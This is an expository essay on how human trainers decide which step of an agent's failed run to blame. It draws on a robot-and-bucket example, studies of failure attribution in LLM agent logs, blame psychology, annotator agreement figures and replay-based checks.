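A robot that learned from a mark on step 1 would avoid picking up buckets, so it could no longer mop. A mark on step 7 would usefully teach it to go back for a bucket, but it might still put the next one in a doorway. The mark on step 3 is the most useful if the robot could have known that the door might open. If it had no reason to expect that until someone called out at step 5 that they were coming in, then continuing to wipe at step 5 was the first action it should have known was risky.

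The mathematics is ambiguous in the same way, because the advantage of an action depends on what the robot does afterwards. If the robot carries on as usual and never goes back for buckets, only step 3 makes matters worse. If it acts perfectly from then on, leaving the bucket in the doorway only adds the time needed to fetch it, and the loss comes at step 7, when the last chance to fetch it passes. ARC's formula assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, and it picked out step 3 in the earlier example only because the robot there could not move the bucket again.

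Researchers who study failed runs of language-model agents have used different definitions of the cause. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and acting correctly from then on, would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Picking up a bucket is not a mistake, so this definition picks out step 3. But they instructed annotators to find the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may not be the earliest, and then a step by that agent.

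Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) use nearly the same definition for coding agents in *TrajAudit*, except that a step counts if any alternative at that point would have led to success. Taken literally, that definition picks out step 1. But under their guideline, annotators mark a step only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, which could be step 2 or step 3.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. That point is step 7 if the door was bound to open at step 9, or the moment the door moved if it might have stayed shut. Under their rule, responsibility also depends on whose job it was to catch the mistake. If one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, assigned to verify facts, lets it through, the second agent is responsible.

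Such differences can change a large share of the marks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, re-examined 88 of the Who&When runs to find the earliest fault that led to the final failure. It matched the human-labelled step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, the agents' plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. A language model did the new annotation, so some of the mismatches are probably its errors, and the comparison doesn't measure how often people disagree.

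### Blame in chains of events

Psychologists have mostly studied blame among people, often with stories in which one event leads to another. In *Judgments of Cause and Blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008), participants read about sequences of events that ended badly and rated how far each key event was a cause and how far it was to blame. The first experiment varied where an event came in the chain and whether it was an intentional action, an unintentional action or a physical event. Participants gave higher ratings to later events than to earlier ones, and to intentional actions than to the other two kinds. In the second experiment, foreseeability had a strong effect, with participants rating an action as more blameworthy and more of a cause when its result was easy to foresee.

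In the bucket example, foreseeability would lead trainers to mark step 3, but position in the chain would lead them to mark whatever happened just before the flood. It also seems that the trainer's view of what the robot should have known would still affect the answer if the question were "What caused this?" instead of "What was at fault?"

But people don't always blame the latest event. In *When Contributions Make a Difference* (2012), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had participants judge teams whose members took turns at a challenge. The last player received less blame or credit if the team's result was already settled before their turn. In a second experiment, this discount appeared only if the player knew the result was settled. A trainer who reasons this way would not blame the wiping at step 9, since by then it made no difference to the bucket.

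People are also more likely to blame an unusual event, at least when it breaks a rule. In a story by Knobe and Fraser (2008), a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist later needs a pen and there are none left. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem. By the same logic, a trainer whose household has a rule about keeping doorways clear should find step 3 more readily. In a household where a bucket always stands in the doorway, the door's movement would look out of place instead.

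The participants in these experiments knew the whole chain of events, so the results provide little evidence about whether people favour what they happened to see. A trainer who finds water on the floor may not know that the bucket had been in the doorway. Incomplete records hinder even specialists. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When runs because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they were given.

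### The same step after good and bad behaviour

People also judge an agent by comparing it with its past behavior. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two runs, a bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright one took a detour around them, and a good one took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour.

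Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The table shows their ratings of the first step of the third run, which was the same for every participant.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The standard deviations were between 21 and 25, so the means after bad and alright behaviour were about 1.2 standard deviations apart, a large effect. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant.

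MacGlashan and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures an action against the agent's current policy. In the earlier bucket example, a flood has a reward of −1 and follows 60% of the time when the bucket is in the doorway. If the robot leaves the bucket there in a share p of its runs, the advantage of doing so is

A = −0.6 · (1 − p)

The advantage of doing this is −0.54 for a robot that does it in one run out of ten, and 0 for a robot that always does it. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage exactly would object strongly when the first robot did it, but wouldn't object when the second did.

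A dog that had always taken the detour did nothing worse than usual on its third run, so the advantage of its first step was zero, yet the participants' mean rating was −18.3. They must have been comparing the dog with what they wanted from it as well as with what it had done before. Some may also have been losing patience, since they had already punished the same detour twice and the researchers had programmed the dog to ignore their feedback.

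Ratings that change as the learner improves are a problem for an algorithm such as TAMER, which treats the judgement of an action as a fixed property of that action. If one trainer's rating of a step fell from 9.8 to −18.3 as the dog improved, the average would be about −4, and the agent would learn that the step hardly matters. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, treats each judgement as an estimate of the action's advantage at that moment and updates the policy directly. They used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours.

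The study shows that earlier behaviour changes the judgement h, but because the participants had to rate every step, it doesn't show that earlier behaviour also changes the pointer p. Still, a trainer who marks only what stands out may well stop noticing a bucket that is in the doorway every day.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) give a further reason not to read feedback as a plain measurement. *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* compared two accounts of teaching. In the first, teachers give rewards and punishments for a learner to maximise or avoid. In the second, they use them as signals to a learner who will work out what they are trying to teach. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured the second way of teaching. A trainer who thinks like this may mark the step that makes the lesson clearest. For the bucket, that might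 be step 2, where the robot turns towards the doorway, even though step 3 created the danger. Sophie's trainers were also sending a message when they clicked on objects to show her what to do next.

### How often experts pick the same step

Language-model agents leave a written record of everything they do, so several people can search the same failed run for the decisive step, but the search is slow. The three experts who labelled the Who&When dataset spent about 84 hours on it, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they all agreed. Because they had divided the runs among themselves, the dataset can't be used to tell how often all three would have agreed from the start.

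Its successors provide better figures. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators label each of 486 failed runs from customer-service and coding tasks. Wang, Xie and Huo had two annotators label 102 coding runs, and the two annotators behind *Failure as a Process* (2026) labelled 1,184. These studies report kappa, a measure that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

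κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than guessing. Two people who guess will rarely pick the same step in a run of 50, so κ is close to the share of runs on which the markers agree. Chen and colleagues use a related measure, alpha, which is scaled the same way.

| Study | Runs | What annotators looked for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 400 | Earliest mistake responsible for the failure | 0.91 |
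| Qi and colleagues, coding | 86 | The same | 0.67 |
| Wang, Xie and Huo | 102 | Earliest decisive error | 0.78 |
| *Failure as a Process* | 1,184 | Several labels, including where the errors began | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | Point at which failure became inevitable | 0.64 |

These values are high for such a difficult task, but the conditions were favourable. Wang, Xie and Huo started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks or unfair tests. They then removed every run that failed more than one test, because such a run may have several separate causes. The annotators for *Failure as a Process* had help from a language model, which may have led both of them to the same step. Chen and colleagues also divided their runs among three annotators, so it is unclear how many runs their figure covers. Qi and colleagues' lowest value comes from the coding runs, which averaged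 120 steps, compared with 29 for customer service. In about 8% of the coding runs, no two of the three annotators chose the same step.

Agreement looks much worse when annotators receive no definition. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts annotated 289 failed runs and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28% and only one marked 56%. These shares imply that if one expert marked a step, the chance that a given colleague also marked it was about 48%.

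In and colleagues conclude that many failures have more than one defensible cause. In their example, an analyst who expects agents to search the web first blames a different step from an analyst who thinks it's fine to start by writing code. Such analysts would be disagreeing about what counts as a mistake. But the figures would look the same if each expert had overlooked some of the mistakes. To tell these two explanations apart, the experts would have to label the same runs again some time later.

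Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 mistakes in a sample of 50 failed runs, or nearly eight per run. One mistake in each run was decisive, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. A trainer who marks the first thing that looks wrong will therefore often mark a mistake that did no lasting harm.

High agreement does not make a mark correct, either, because every trainer could mark the same wrong step. Something close to this happened in Who&When, where Wang, Wen and colleagues found that 25 of the 58 runs from one system ended in the same way. A content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. In 21 of these 25 runs, the annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinating one. Earlier mistakes may have caused some of those runs to fail anyway. But the annotators could not blame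 the software, because the guideline required them to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

### Not sure, or somewhere around here

A trainer who has to choose one of twelve steps will choose one even if they don't know the answer. *FRESH*, by Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), let the trainer answer "not sure" instead. The trainer watched recordings of an agent playing the Atari games Bowling and Skiing and judged its actions and the resulting situations as good or bad. Answering "not sure" or skipping the rest of a recording had no effect on the agent's training. The agent's average score was 21% higher than a human expert's in Bowling and equal to it in Skiing. Xiao and colleagues did not compare this with a trainer who had to judge everything, so the contribution of "not sure" is unknown.

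The value of a "not sure" option depends on who uses it. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 marks fall on step 3 and 60 on step 9, the wrong step. If a quarter of each group answers "not sure" instead, 30 and 45 marks remain, and step 9 leads by the same ratio. If half of those who would have marked step 9 answer "not sure", but only a tenth of those who would have marked step 3 do, step 3 leads by 36 marks to 30. The option therefore removes errors, even systematic ones, that trainers suspect they are making, but not the errors of a trainer who is certain that the door was to blame.

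FRESH also has an automatic version of "not sure". Ten copies of the last part of its network learn from different random samples of the feedback, and the agent ignores predictions on which the copies disagree too much. With only one copy, the agent scored below the human expert in Bowling. A stricter limit that rejected about 15% of the predictions about actions also lowered the score. This filter is suited to scattered errors, which make the copies disagree. If most trainers mark the same wrong step, the copies will agree on it and the filter won't remove the error.

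Trainers can also mark a range. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, annotators mark a critical step and a span of acceptable answers around it. Each run had a single annotator, so there is no agreement figure. The closest evidence is Wang, Wen and colleagues' comparison with the Who&When labels, where counting adjacent steps as a match raised the number of matches from 40 to 52 out of 88 but left three-quarters of the mismatches.

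A range therefore helps when a trainer narrowly misses the right step, even if the trainer is always a step late. It helps little when the trainer blames the visible accident, because a range that includes both step 3 and step 9 covers seven of the twelve steps.

COACH offers a cruder kind of range by letting the trainer choose how far back a judgement reaches. The judgement counts in full for the latest step, and its weight is multiplied by λ for each step further back. If step 12 is the latest, step 3 gets 0.2% of its weight with λ at 0.5 and 63% with λ at 0.95. The trainer can indicate that the mistake happened a while ago without identifying step 3, but the steps after it always get more of the blame.

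*SearchAuditor* also gives its annotators a tie-breaking rule. When bad information first appears in a search result, they mark the search step if the search itself was faulty, and otherwise the first step that misused the result. A similar rule for household tasks might be "mark the action that put the object there, not the moment it fell". Such a rule targets a particular systematic error and adds only a line to the instructions.

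### Correcting for a known bias

ARC's α and the noise parameters in the Wargus study make an algorithm give less weight to all marks, which helps with scattered errors but not with systematic ones. An algorithm can do better if it accounts for which way people err.

Suppose tests with known causes have shown the following. When an early action causes delayed harm, 40% of trainers mark that action and 60% mark whatever the robot was doing when the harm appeared. When the later action really is the cause, 95% mark it and 5% mark the early one. A mark on step 3 is then 0.40/0.05, or 8, times as likely if step 3 is the cause. A mark on step 9 is only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, times as likely if step 9 is the cause. With two marks on step 3 and three on step 9, the odds favour step 3 by

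8² / 1.58³ ≈ 16 to 1

although step 9 has more marks, and assuming that both were equally likely beforehand. The correction is only as good as the percentages. They have to come from cases in which someone has established the cause independently, and they may differ from one trainer or task to another.

### Changing the action

One can also ask the trainer a more exact question: "What is the first thing the robot should have done differently, so that the floor would have stayed dry?" The word "should" rules out step 1, and "first" rules out step 7. Experts in the study by In and colleagues wrote down the ideal action for every step they marked, and those in the study by Wang, Xie and Huo explained how the marked step led to the failure. Neither study tested whether these written answers changed the marks. Agreement was 0.78 with an exact definition and 48% without one, which is encouraging,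 but the study that reported 0.78 had also removed the runs most likely to cause disagreement.

An exact question makes clear which kind of cause the trainer should look for, and it may also keep some trainers from marking the visible accident. A trainer who starts to answer "step 9" has to say what the robot should have done then instead of wiping the table, and nothing it could have done at that point would have saved the floor. The question can't help a trainer who doesn't know that the bucket was in the doorway.

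The surest check is to change the marked action and run the rest again. In 30 of Wang, Xie and Huo's coding runs, the annotators replaced the marked step with a corrected one, without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. If such corrections worked less than 90% of the time, the chance of all 30 succeeding would have been under 5%. Wang, Xie and Huo point out that this doesn't prove the marked step was the only cause, and correcting a later step might also have made some of the runs succeed.

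In the bucket example, the floor stays dry if the robot either puts the bucket against the wall at step 3 or goes back at step 7. If it only stops wiping the table at step 9, the flood still happens. Replaying the run with the marked step changed therefore shows that a mark on step 9 is wrong, however many trainers chose it, so replaying can correct systematic errors as well as scattered ones. It can't settle whether step 3 or step 7 is the right mark, because that is a disagreement about what the question means.

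Checking a mark takes a few more replays when the outcome depends on chance. If the door knocks the bucket over only 60% of the time, the floor stays dry in 40% of replays even when the change being tested has nothing to do with the flood. Four dry floors in a row would happen by luck only 2.6% of the time, so about four replays are enough to test one mark. In the earlier calculation, searching all twelve steps without a mark took about 240 runs.

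A correction also needs time to take effect. When Chen and colleagues let a program test suspect steps in this way, they watched only the next three steps. Many failures came from the design of the whole system, so one correction could not guarantee success. In a real flat, nobody can restore the morning's state, but the trainer can put an empty bucket in the doorway and open the door.
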